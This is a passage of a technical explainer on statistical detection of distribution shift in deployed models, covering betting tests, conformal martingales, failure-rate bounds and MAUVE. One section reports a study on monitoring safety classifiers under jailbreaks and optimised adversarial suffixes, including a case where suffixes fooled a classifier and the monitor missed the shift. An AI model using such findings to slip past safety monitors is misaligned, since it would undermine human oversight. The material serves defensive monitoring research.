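Repeatedly testing one growing log causes fewer false alarms than running independent tests, because each result resembles the last. Even so, 50 evenly spaced tests of the accumulating data raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32%, and testing indefinitely will eventually produce a false alarm. Simulations in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) show the same inflation under continuous monitoring, and show that correcting for the number of tests greatly reduces the power to detect a shift. With 30 daily tests, the simplest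 correction lowers the p-value threshold from 5% to 0.17%, and the company must choose the number of tests in advance.

### Betting on the critic

Testing by betting allows any number of looks. In the version of Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*, the company would start with an imaginary wealth of 1 and repeat these steps:

1. Toss a fair coin. On heads, take a new question from the evaluation bank, and on tails, take the next one from the log.
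2. Let the critic guess the source from the question alone, and stake a fraction λ of the wealth on its guess.
3. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λ if the guess is right and by 1 − λ if it is wrong.
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth has reached 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

If P = Q, the question gives no information about the coin, so every critic is right with probability ½, and the expected factor by which each bet multiplies the wealth is ½(1 + λ) + ½(1 − λ) = 1. If P and Q differ and the critic has learned part of the difference, it is right more than half the time, and with a suitable stake λ the wealth grows exponentially.

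Ville's inequality turns this into a guarantee. If a process starts at 1, never becomes negative, and has an expected next value no higher than its current value, the probability that it ever reaches a level c is at most 1/c. *Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting* (Ramdas, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose the company freezes its wealth when it first reaches 20, or after N rounds if it never does. The expected frozen wealth is at most 1, since no bet was favourable. In every run with an alarm the frozen wealth is at least 20, so the probability of an alarm is at most 1/20. This bound holds for every N, so it also holds for a monitor that runs indefinitely.

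The bound covers the whole path of the wealth, so checking the wealth after every question adds no false alarms. The company can also stop early or extend the test based on what it has seen so far. If the wealth peaks at 12, the p-value is 1/12. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention a slightly more powerful rule for an analyst who has to stop before any alarm. The analyst draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and raises the alarm if the current wealth is at least U/α. With a wealth of 12 and α = 5%, this rule raises the alarm 60% of the time.

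### How long an alarm takes

Suppose the critic is right 55% of the time and the company stakes 10% of its wealth. The average change in log wealth per observation is

0.55 log 1.1 + 0.45 log 0.9 = 0.005

Since ln 20 is about 3, the wealth takes about 600 observations to reach 20, and half of those observations come from the log. The number varies widely by chance, with roughly a tenth of runs finishing within 200 observations and another tenth needing more than 1,200.

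With the best stake, a betting test whose critic is right 60% of the time takes about 150 observations on average to raise an alarm, and one whose critic is right 51% of the time takes about 15,000. The one-off classifier test needs about as many held-out points for 80% power, but fewer than two-thirds of betting tests have raised an alarm after that many observations.

The best stake, as a fraction of wealth, is twice the accuracy minus 1, which is 10% for the 55% critic. Staking 20% would leave its wealth roughly flat, and staking 50% would quickly lose most of it. The accuracy is unknown in practice, so Podkopaev and Ramdas start with a stake of zero and adjust it after each result, never staking more than half the wealth. For a fixed critic, they prove that log wealth eventually grows by at least (accuracy − ½)² per observation. That is 0.0025 for the 55% critic, half the growth rate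 with the best stake.

Bets on right and wrong guesses ignore how confident the critic is. Ramdas derives the fastest growth that any valid test can achieve, and a bet that achieves it. Each round uses one evaluation question x and one logged question y. If η(x) is the critic's probability that x came from the evaluation data, the wealth is multiplied by

4η(x)(1 − η(y))

When P = Q and η has average a, each pair multiplies wealth by an expected factor of 4a(1 − a), which is never above 1. With the ideal critic, log wealth grows by an average of KL(P||M) + KL(Q||M) per pair, where M is an equal mixture of P and Q. For the Spanish example this is 0.065 nats, so an alarm takes about 46 pairs, or 92 questions. Betting on the same critic's guesses, which are right 60% of the time, takes about 150 questions.

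Any critic other than the ideal one loses growth equal to its excess cross-entropy, so overconfidence can sharply reduce the wealth. If the critic gives an evaluation question only a 1% chance of being one, the wealth falls by at least 96% in that round. In simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that full bets of this kind worked best when the ideal critic was known, but smaller, adaptive stakes worked better when the critic had to learn.

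### Training the critic along the way

The guarantee requires each bet to be fair given everything that happened before it. The company can therefore use past data in any way to choose the next critic and the next stake, as long as it bets on each question before training on it. Under Ramdas's protocol, it may fine-tune an entire neural network after each bet and train on old questions repeatedly, but it may not revise old bets. Even the averages that some networks use to rescale their inputs must come from earlier data. Unlike the one-off test, this method doesn't require setting aside half the data for training.

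Fine-tuning can also make a critic worse, so Ramdas splits the initial wealth equally between a critic with a frozen network and a fine-tuned one. The total wealth is always at least half of what it would have been with the better critic alone, so for a 55% critic the split requires at most about 140 extra observations.

Shekhar and Ramdas (2021) had earlier built a test of this kind from maximum mean discrepancy in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*. Their test multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(g(x) − g(y)), where the critic g is computed from a kernel and past data and takes values between −½ and ½. Podkopaev and Ramdas replaced the kernel critic with a classifier because a good kernel for images is hard to choose. They compared the two tests on 802 photographs of positive and negative facial expressions. Given enough photographs, both tests always detected the difference, but the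 classifier test needed fewer.

Both tests also remain valid when P and Q change together, for example when customers of two regional websites all start writing about Christmas deliveries. Repeated messages from one customer are a bigger problem, because a critic trained on the first few can recognise the others as logged questions and win its bets even when there is no shift. Keeping only one message per customer avoids this.

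### When the evaluation sample runs out

Every round of these tests uses up evaluation questions, and the company may have only 1,000. Ramdas's bound for samples of unequal size implies that the expected log wealth from n_P evaluation questions is at most n_P × KL(P||Q), no matter how many deployment questions the company logs. With 1,000 evaluation questions, the expected log wealth therefore cannot reach log 20 if KL(P||Q) is less than 0.003 nats. For the Spanish shift, KL(P||Q) is 0.12 nats, far above that limit.

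If the company keeps reusing the same 1,000 questions, the test compares the log with those questions instead of with P. Suppose Spanish makes up 10% of P but 11% of the 1,000 questions, which is about one standard error too high. A betting test that treats 11% as the true share can gain about 0.0005 nats per logged question, so it can reach a wealth of 20 after about 6,000 logged questions even if there is no shift.

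### Conformal martingales

A conformal martingale is also a betting method, but it does not need a fresh evaluation input in every round. It scores how strange each input is, for example by its distance to its nearest neighbour in a reference sample. The conformal p-value of a new input is the share of all the scores, including its own, that are at least as high as its own, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally probable, this p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. One can then bet on small p-values by multiplying the wealth by 1.5 − p. This factor averages 1 when the p-values are uniform, and the wealth grows when strange inputs become common.

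Ville's inequality applies if the p-values are also independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that they are independent if each input joins the reference sample after its p-value is calculated, but positively dependent if the reference sample stays fixed. But a growing sample also takes in shifted inputs, so later ones gradually stop looking unusual.

P-values computed from the same fixed reference sample all share that sample's random error. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) gives the distribution of the true false-positive rate from flagging every input with a p-value of at most 1%. The true rate exceeds 1.5% for about 7% of reference samples with 1,000 points and about 3% of those with 1,600. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) shows that collecting more test points does not average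 this error away.

An ordinary conformal martingale raises an alarm for harmless shifts as well as harmful ones. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by weighting each reference score by the estimated likelihood ratio at its input. The null hypothesis is then a covariate shift with exactly that ratio, so an alarm means either that the relation between inputs and labels has changed or that the estimated ratio is wrong. The main martingale needs labels because it scores prediction errors. A second martingale monitors only the inputs, and the system starts estimating the ratio when this one raises an alarm. If the main martingale raises an alarm and the second does not, *WATCH* diagnoses a concept shift.

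In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of patients without making the model's 90% prediction intervals less reliable. The ordinary martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, but the weighted one did not. They also introduced concept shifts into three datasets. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the weighted martingale took an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations to detect them. A method from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, which monitors how often the intervals miss the true value, took 537, 603 and 803. The ordinary martingale was about as fast as the weighted one, so the weights helped only by avoiding unnecessary alarms on harmless shifts.

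Prinster and colleagues later corrected their central theorem. They had originally claimed that their weighted p-values are always independent under the null hypothesis, but they found a counterexample with three observations. The corrected theorem guarantees independence if each observation depends only on which values came before it, not on their order. They report that their experiments are unaffected because the covariate-shift hypothesis satisfies this condition.

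### Windows, change points and gradual drift

The detection delay is the number of observations between a shift and its alarm. A betting test can have a long delay if the shift comes late. If the company keeps staking 10% while there is no shift, log wealth falls by about 0.005 per observation, so after 600 observations the wealth is typically about 1/20. If the shift comes then, betting with the 55% critic takes about 1,200 more observations to bring the wealth to 20, instead of 600.

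Change-point methods avoid this by allowing for every possible starting time. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure divides the current wealth by the wealth at each earlier time, adds up these ratios, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches c. Losses from before the shift cancel in the ratios. The guarantee is weaker, however, because it applies to the average run length, which *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) defines as the average number of observations between false alarms. With no shift, the procedure will eventually raise a false alarm, but only after at least c observations on average. Prinster and colleagues set c to 20,000, and the three delays fell to 102, 156 and 143. At that setting, a company that logs 1,000 questions a day could face a false alarm about every 20 days.

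Windowed methods instead compare the latest w inputs with a reference sample and move the window forward one input at a time. Neighbouring windows share all but one input, so their results are strongly correlated. According to *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, a threshold chosen to guarantee a minimum average run length can produce one that is orders of magnitude longer, which makes the detector far less sensitive than it needs to be.

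Simulation can give better thresholds. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (2021) uses a large reference sample to simulate streams without a shift, and sets thresholds that keep the false-alarm probability constant at every step. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) points out that uniform random numbers are enough to simulate conformal martingales with independent p-values, whatever P is.

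The choice of reference sample matters when drift is gradual. If the company compares this week with last week, a slow drift moves both samples and may never produce a large difference. Comparing each week with a fixed evaluation sample lets the difference build up. A short window can still miss a small, persistent change, which the cumulative sum method (CUSUM) can detect by adding up small deviations until they pass a threshold.

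### A test on safety classifiers

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitored four models that score how likely a prompt is to be harmful. Two are small text classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two are large language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. The monitor used only the scores. It used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream.

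Each of the 800 streams had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The shifts were paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish (a mixed language spoken in Singapore), harmful passages inside long texts, jailbreaks from public collections, and harmful prompts with a suffix optimised to fool a classifier. The table gives the mean delay, measured in prompts.

| Classifier | Paraphrase | Singlish | Long text | Jailbreaks | Suffix |
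|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

Every shifted stream eventually set off an alarm. In 694 of the 800 cases (87%), the alarm came after the shift and a paired stream without a shift set off none. The other 106 cases involved false alarms. False-alarm rates on the paired streams ranged from 2% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. Leong set the thresholds using some of the same harmless prompts, so these rates are not an independent check.

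The shifts were also unusually easy to detect, because mostly harmful prompts replaced harmless ones. In the long-text condition, the software cut each prompt to 1,000 characters, so the classifier received only harmless text in 200 of the 300 examples. A separate experiment used 22 prompts with suffixes that had fooled DeBERTa. DeBERTa gave most of them the low scores typical of harmless prompts, and the monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

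In simulations where a small, constant share of prompts was shifted, the windowed monitor detected the change at least 80% of the time once that share reached 20%. CUSUM did so at 4% but took about 930 prompts. The simulations used artificial scores. In another experiment, CUSUM's false-alarm rate on mixed harmless traffic was about 7% in one run and nearly 100% in the other.

Leong also compared the windowed monitor with a betting test on a gradual shift in which the share of paraphrased harmful prompts rose to 30% over 50 steps. The betting test detected the shift in all ten streams and the windowed monitor in four. However, the betting test used 500 reference scores and the windowed monitor only 100. When both used the same 500, both detected the shift in every stream, and the windowed monitor took 72 steps while the betting test took 123. Leong therefore withdrew an earlier claim that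 betting was better at detecting weak shifts.

The betting test's reference mean was an estimate. In simulated streams of 500 prompts without a shift, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.8% when the mean was known, 4.5% when Leong estimated it from 500 scores, and 2.2% when the estimate used 2,000 scores.

Reweighting after an alarm often failed. For three of the four classifiers, the model that estimated the likelihood ratio separated the reference and new embeddings perfectly, so every reference example got the same minimum weight. Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before estimating the ratio fixed this for the two language models on the jailbreak shift.

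Ordinary variety in harmless traffic caused false alarms. When Leong mixed in creative writing, code and multi-turn conversations, the windowed monitor's false-alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

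## What a detected shift says about evaluation results

An alarm is evidence that the deployment distribution differs from the evaluation distribution, but customers may now be asking questions that the assistant handles just as well. Suppose the assistant failed on 1 in 10,000 evaluation questions. If the company knew the size of the shift, it could calculate an upper limit on the assistant's failure rate in deployment.

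### From a divergence to a failure rate

Let A be the set of questions on which the assistant fails. Its failure rate is P(A) in evaluation and Q(A) in deployment. Total variation is the largest difference of this kind for any event, so

|Q(A) − P(A)| ≤ total variation

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use this inequality in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* to bound how much a classifier's error rate can change. If the total variation is 0.01, the assistant's failure rate in deployment could be as high as 1.01%, about 100 times the evaluation rate.

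Chi-squared gives a limit that depends on how rare the failures were. Write 1_A for the function that is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. Q(A) is the average of r × 1_A under P. Since r − 1 averages 0 under P, subtracting the constant P(A) from 1_A changes nothing:

Q(A) − P(A) = E_P[(r − 1)(1_A − P(A))]

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average square of r − 1 is the chi-squared divergence, and that of 1_A − P(A) is P(A)(1 − P(A)). Therefore

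|Q(A) − P(A)| ≤ √(chi-squared × P(A)(1 − P(A)))

With a chi-squared divergence of 0.04, the right side is √(0.04 × 0.0001) = 0.002, so the deployment failure rate is at most about 0.21%. The rate reaches this limit if r is 21 on every question the assistant gets wrong and slightly below 1 on all others.

In the example where the share of Spanish rises from 10% to 30%, the failure rate was 1 in 10,000 before the shift. Each measure of the shift gives a different limit on the failure rate after it.

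| What the company knows | Highest possible failure rate |
|---|---|
| Total variation is 0.20 | 20% |
| KL is 0.15 nats | 3.2% |
| Chi-squared is 0.44 | 0.68% |
| r is never above 3 | 0.03% |

The KL row uses the data-processing inequality, which implies that the KL divergence between the two failure rates, treated as distributions over "fails" and "succeeds", cannot exceed 0.15 nats. The last row gives the true worst case, in which every failure is on a Spanish question. A single number for the whole shift is much less informative than the ratio because it does not rule out a large increase confined to the failures.

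The failure rate measured in evaluation is also an estimate. One failure in 10,000 test questions is consistent with a true rate of up to 4.7 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. Using that higher rate raises the limit on the deployment failure rate from 0.21% to 0.48% for a chi-squared divergence of 0.04. All these limits assume that the same questions cause failures in deployment as in evaluation. Under concept shift, the inequalities apply only to the divergence between the distributions of question-outcome pairs, which the company cannot measure without labels.

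### Why samples cannot supply an upper bound

To use these limits, the company needs an upper bound on the divergence, but variational estimators give lower bounds. If a critic's held-out score shows that the total variation is at least 0.01, the true value could still be 0.5. A better critic can raise the lower bound but cannot provide an upper bound.

No other method can give an upper bound on total variation in general. Let P be a continuous distribution, draw a billion points from it, and let Q be the uniform distribution over those points. The total variation is 1, because the event "the input is one of the billion points" has probability 1 under Q and 0 under P. A sample of 1,000 from Q has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing a repeated point, and reaching a 50% chance takes about 37,000 draws. Without a repeat, the sample looks exactly like one from P, because each of its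 points originally came from P. Any procedure that certifies a small total variation when P = Q would therefore wrongly certify one here almost as often.

This example also shows how much total variation can overstate the danger. If the assistant's failures are unrelated to which points were drawn, it fails on about 100,000 of the billion points, so the failure rate is still almost exactly 1 in 10,000. The rate would rise to 100% only if the assistant failed on every one of those points.

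A rare new kind of input is a more realistic problem. Suppose the company launches a gift card, and one customer question in 1,000 is now about it. If the assistant answers all of these wrongly, its failure rate rises from 0.01% to 0.11%. But 1,000 logged questions have a 37% chance of including none about the gift card, in which case no analysis of the samples can reveal the change. With 3,000 logged questions, the chance of including at least one is 95%, though a two-sample test would not detect a shift from one unusual question.

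The total variation in this case is only 0.001, and the limit it gives on the failure rate is almost exact. The chi-squared limit is useless because the evaluation could never have contained a question about the gift card, which makes the divergence infinite. When failures are this rare, a shift can multiply the failure rate by 11 and still be too small for the tests to detect.

### Restricting the failures of interest

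Samples can give upper bounds on how much failure rates differ between evaluation and deployment if the company specifies in advance which failures it cares about. Suppose it has 100 yes/no checks that software can run on any answer, such as whether the answer promises a refund or contains another customer's address. The company runs them on 10,000 evaluation answers and 10,000 logged answers, then compares the two rates for each check. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a measured difference between two samples of n answers each is wrong by more than t is at most 2exp(−nt²). Allowing each difference a probability of 0.05/100 gives a t of about 2.9 percentage points, so all 100 measured differences are within that margin of the true ones, with 95% confidence.

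The largest true difference, an integral probability metric for this class of checks, is at most the largest measured difference plus the margin. The margin depends on the logarithm of the number of checks, so a million checks would widen it only from 2.9 to 4.2 points. But the company must fix the list of checks before looking at the data, and the bound does not cover failures outside that list.

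A margin of 2.9 points is too wide to measure a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Counting failures in logged answers works better when failures are rare. If a check finds no failures in 10,000 logged answers, the true rate of the failure it looks for is below 0.08%. This bound holds for all such checks at once with 95% confidence.

Software often cannot recognise a wrong answer. For a classifier f, one can instead restrict the rule that determines the right answers. Suppose the correct label of an input x is g(x), both in evaluation and in deployment, and g belongs to a known class H. The failure rate of f is then the rate at which f and g disagree. Although g is unknown, the change in this rate cannot exceed

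sup over h in H of |Q(f ≠ h) − P(f ≠ h)|

because g is one of the functions h. This quantity can be estimated without labels, since one can run f and h on any input. However, the search includes functions that are plainly wrong on the evaluation data, so the limit can be large even when the shift does no harm. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues object that monitors based on such bounds raise too many false alarms.

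### Detectors based on disagreement

One refinement is to consider only classifiers that do well on familiar data. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023) does this with a method called Detectron, which trains new classifiers to give correct answers on the training data while disagreeing with the deployed classifier f on a batch of unlabelled deployment inputs. If the training data determine the answers to those inputs, a new classifier can't disagree with f much without also making mistakes on familiar data. If it can disagree often without making such mistakes, the training data give little support to f's answers.

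Detectron puts accuracy ahead of disagreement. With m deployment inputs, each disagreement counts 1/(m + 1) as much as a correct answer on one training example, so disagreeing on the whole batch counts less than one correct answer. Detectron trains up to five classifiers in turn, each on the inputs where all the earlier ones agreed with f. The test statistic is the share of inputs on which at least one classifier disagrees with f. To set the threshold, Detectron repeats the procedure 100 times on unshifted batches of the same size. A second version doesn't count disagreements but compares the entropy of the classifiers' combined predictions, which measures how uncertain they are.

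Retraining classifiers for every batch is slow and requires the training data. D3M, a method by Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, avoids both problems. It gives the deployed network a Bayesian last layer, which produces a distribution over class scores for each input. D3M draws many sets of predictions from this distribution, measures how often each set disagrees with the network's usual predictions, and keeps the highest disagreement rate. It raises an alarm if this rate is unusually high compared with the rates on unshifted batches.

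Both papers use three datasets where the shift is known to reduce accuracy: CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10), Camelyon17 (lymph node images from different hospitals) and a set of heart disease records from different hospitals. The table shows how often each method detected the shift from 10 or 50 inputs. The Detectron figures are for the entropy version.

| Dataset | Inputs | Detectron | D3M | Classifier test | MMD with a learned kernel |
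|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 35% | 40% | 3% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 92% | 74% | 4% | 5% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 97% | 89% | 11% | 42% |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 100% | 99% | 59% | 69% |
| Heart disease | 10 | 45% | 38% | 15% | 9% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 100% | 69% | 98% | 27% |

The comparison favors D3M, which ran at a 10% false-alarm rate while the other methods were tested at 5%. D3M's results also varied widely between runs. On batches of 50 heart patients, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. Detectron has a large advantage on small batches, probably because it starts from a trained classifier and all of that classifier's labelled training data.

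Since every shift in the table was harmful, these results don't show that either method ignores harmless ones. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues tested this on hospital records, with a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained it on data from before 2018 and ran it on data from each later half-year. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. When they instead trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, performance fell and all the methods detected the shift.

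Even so, an alarm from either method does not prove that f has become less accurate, because new classifiers may disagree with f where f is right. The theory behind D3M shows only that if f has become less accurate and the correct labelling rule g has not changed, then some classifier that is accurate on the training data, namely g itself, disagrees with f more often in deployment. For the converse, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues assume that total variation is at most κ and that disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε limits the classifiers' error rates on the training distribution. But disagreement between f and another classifier is an event, so its probability can't rise by more than the total variation, which is at most κ. The two assumptions therefore can't both hold for any positive κ.

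The methods can also miss harm. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that Detectron may fail if the deployed model comes from too limited a function class. For example, if a classifier uses only the length of a message, every length-based classifier that fits the training data may give the same answers in deployment, even if length no longer predicts the right answer. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues prove that an idealised version of D3M has a detection rate close to its false-alarm rate, however many inputs the monitor collects, if classifiers can disagree with f at least as much on training data as in deployment. This is less likely when f is more accurate, because accurate classifiers can then disagree with it less on familiar data.

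### Reweighting the evaluation results

Under covariate shift, the company can estimate the new failure rate from its old test results by weighting each one by the likelihood ratio:

(sum of r(x_i) × loss_i) / (sum of r(x_i))

Here loss_i is 1 if the assistant failed on test question x_i and 0 otherwise. Suppose it fails on 12% of Spanish questions and 5% of others. With 10% of the test in Spanish, the evaluation failure rate is 5.7%. Weighting the Spanish results by 3 and the rest by 0.78 gives 7.1%, which is the correct rate when 30% of questions are in Spanish.

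Unequal weights make the average less precise, because a few results count for more than the rest. If the weights are unrelated to the losses, the weighted average of n results is about as precise as an ordinary average of

n/(1 + chi-squared)

results. This number is the effective sample size. It comes from the fact that the variance of a weighted average is proportional to the sum of the squared weights divided by the square of their sum, and r² averages 1 + chi-squared under P. For 1,000 test questions:

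| Shift | Chi-squared | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish from 10% to 30% | 0.44 | 692 |
| N(0,1) to N(1,1) | 1.72 | 368 |
| N(0,1) to N(2,1) | 53.6 | 18 |
| N(0,1) to N(3,1) | 8,102 | 0.1 |

An effective sample size below 1 means that the test contains essentially no information about deployment. The formula can overstate the effective sample size when failures occur mainly where r is large. If the assistant fails on 12% of Spanish questions and never on others, the effective sample size in the first row is about 340, because the whole estimate depends on 100 Spanish test questions.

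*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* notes that guarantees based on reweighting typically become vacuous when the weights have no upper limit, as happens when deployment includes inputs that could not appear in evaluation. Reweighting also cannot reveal failures that the evaluation missed. If the assistant passed all 1,000 test questions, its reweighted failure rate is 0 whatever the weights. In practice, the weights r are also estimates, and their errors grow with the size of the shift.

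Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing Distribution Discrepancy by Sampling Transfer in Unlabeled Data*, turn reweighting into a measure of harmful shift called I-Div:

E_P[|r(x)v(x,y) − 1| × loss]

The factor v(x,y) = q(y|x)/p(y|x) accounts for changes in how labels depend on inputs. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate v without further assumptions, because the deployment data have no labels. They instead choose values of v that make the estimate converge quickly, even if those values don't match the true ones. The simplest choice, v = 1, is the covariate shift assumption. They fit r on the deployed classifier's internal features, so that it reflects differences the classifier can represent. Part of their error bound grows with the squared differences between the weights and 1. For v = 1, the average of these squares is the chi-squared divergence, so I-Div has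 the same problem with large shifts as ordinary reweighting.

The absolute value in the formula makes I-Div an upper bound on the change in failure rate, provided r and v are right, but it also lets harmless shifts score above zero. If the assistant fails on 5% of questions in every language, the shift towards Spanish does not change its failure rate, yet I-Div with v = 1 is 0.02. Conversely, if the loss is 0 on every evaluation example, I-Div is 0 however large the shift.

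In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and used the tenth as the deployment data, repeating this for each class. I-Div and two other methods distinguished the tenth class from the other nine with an AUROC of 100% every time, while MMD with a learned kernel scored between 83% and 99%. The task was too easy to show whether I-Div is better than the other two methods. The experiment also included no harmless shifts, because the classifier could never correctly label a class it had not learned.

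### Tracking failures with labels

Labels for some of the deployment inputs allow the company to measure harm directly. The method in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* works as follows:

1. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the average loss in evaluation.
2. Choose a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.
3. After each new label, update a lower confidence bound on the average loss in deployment so far. The bound must be valid at all times at once.
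4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If each of the two bounds has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long monitoring continues. The losses must have a known range and the labelled examples must be independent, but the deployment distribution may drift in any way.

In one test, the paper applied this method to a network trained on clean handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. The network was given digits that were blurred by motion, crossed by a zigzag line, or moved slightly. Only the moved digits consistently caused alarms, although this change looks the least harmful to a person. In another test, the paper monitored how often sets of predicted labels included the right one for photographs obscured by fog. Only the densest of three levels of fog consistently reduced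 this rate by more than the tolerance of 5 percentage points. A two-sample test on the images could have detected the milder changes too, but it would not have shown whether they did serious harm.

Averaging over the whole deployment period slows detection of a late change. If the failure rate rises from 5% to 15% after 1,000 labels, the average takes another 1,000 labels to reach 10%. A change-point method avoids this problem. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected delay of such a method is shorter for shifts that raise the average loss more, so it detects the most harmful shifts soonest.

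Labels are expensive, so *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many artificial ones. A second model labels the unlabelled inputs, and the monitor calculates the average loss from those labels. It then corrects this average by the mean difference between the losses calculated from true and artificial labels on inputs that have both. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, but a better model makes it less variable.

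Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered questions, using one true label and 15 unlabelled questions per step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average failure rate crossed the threshold at about step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the method with true labels alone at about step 530. The choice of second model made more difference. With adaptive weighting of the artificial labels, the alarm came at step 509 with a small second model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% probability of a false alarm by default, so a stricter monitor would take longer.

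Monitoring without any labels requires stronger assumptions. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces true errors with predicted ones and calibrates a threshold to limit false alarms. In its experiments, the method controlled false alarms well even when the error predictions were imperfect. Zhang and colleagues object that guarantees for label-free methods depend on hard-to-check assumptions about the model's calibration.

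For the assistant that failed on 1 in 10,000 evaluation questions, labeling a modest number of answers can reveal more than comparing inputs. In the worst case allowed by a chi-squared divergence of 0.04, the failure rate rises to 0.21%. The total variation is only 0.002, so a test on the inputs would almost certainly miss the shift unless its critic could already pick out the questions the assistant gets wrong. But if the company checks 1,000 randomly chosen logged answers, it has a 62% chance of finding at least two failures at that failure rate, compared with 0.5% if the rate is still 1 in 10,000. If it checks 3,000 and finds no failures, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate over that period was below 0.1%.

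## Prompts, transcripts and outputs of language models

Turning text into numbers can hide a shift, so the choice of representation limits which shifts a test can find. The data-processing inequality implies that the conversion cannot create a shift.

### Representing text

An embedding model maps prompts with similar meanings to nearby vectors. The vectors mostly reflect topic and language, so they may hardly change if customers ask the same questions but add "answer in one sentence". Hand-picked features, such as length or certain word counts, are easier to interpret, but they miss changes in any feature that wasn't chosen. A language model fine-tuned to distinguish test questions from logged ones works on the text itself and can learn which features matter. With only 1,000 examples from each set, it may instead memorise wording or pick up irrelevant formatting.

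Another option is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. But a new kind of prompt can have low perplexity if it is short, repetitive or otherwise easy to predict, just as the density models gave pictures of house numbers a high likelihood.

Transcripts need extra care because they mix inputs and outputs. A customer's second message depends on the assistant's first answer, so replacing the model can change later messages even if the same customers want the same things. Comparing only first messages avoids this but ignores the rest of the conversation.

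### MAUVE

Pillutla and colleagues introduced MAUVE in 2021 to compare machine-written text with human text. Researchers now also use it to compare prompts. It works as follows:

1. Embed every text in both samples.
2. Pool the embeddings and divide them into k clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points.
3. Count what share of each sample falls into each cluster. This gives two histograms, P and Q.
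4. For each λ between 0 and 1, form the mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q and plot the point with coordinates exp(−c × KL(Q||R)) and exp(−c × KL(P||R)). The constant c is usually 5.
5. Report the area under the resulting curve.

The score is 1 when the histograms are identical and close to 0 when they share no clusters. It remains well defined when a cluster contains points from only one sample, because the mixture R gives that cluster positive probability whenever λ is strictly between 0 and 1.

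The MAUVE score is hard to interpret as the size of a shift. If Spanish rises from 10% to 30% of questions, and there are two clusters, one for Spanish and one for everything else, the total variation is 0.20 and MAUVE is 0.94. If instead 20% of each sample falls into clusters that are absent from the other sample, and the remaining 80% match exactly, the total variation is still 0.20 but MAUVE is 0.50. MAUVE is therefore much more sensitive to new kinds of prompt than to a change in the mix of familiar ones.

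The score also depends on the number of clusters. With too few, Spanish questions may share clusters with the rest, and the score stays near 1. Adding too many lowers the score because of chance differences between the histograms. For two samples of 1,000 from the same distribution, the expected score is above 0.99 with 20 clusters but about 0.97 with 100. A MAUVE score therefore needs a baseline computed from two random samples of the same data, with the same sample size and cluster count.

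*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) identifies the embedding as a key factor in how useful the score is. It reports a rank correlation of 0.971 between scores computed with embeddings from the language models GPT-2 and Grover, which is fairly reassuring. But two embeddings can rank a set of comparisons the same way and still give different scores, so a threshold chosen with one may not suit the other.

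A single score also doesn't show the direction of the difference. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) found that MAUVE could not separate a loss of quality from a loss of diversity in generated text, and proposed two numbers instead. The same distinction is useful for prompts. MAUVE falls both when customers stop asking about half the topics in the test and when they start asking about new ones, but the test leaves some of their questions uncovered only in the second case.

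### How much real prompts shift

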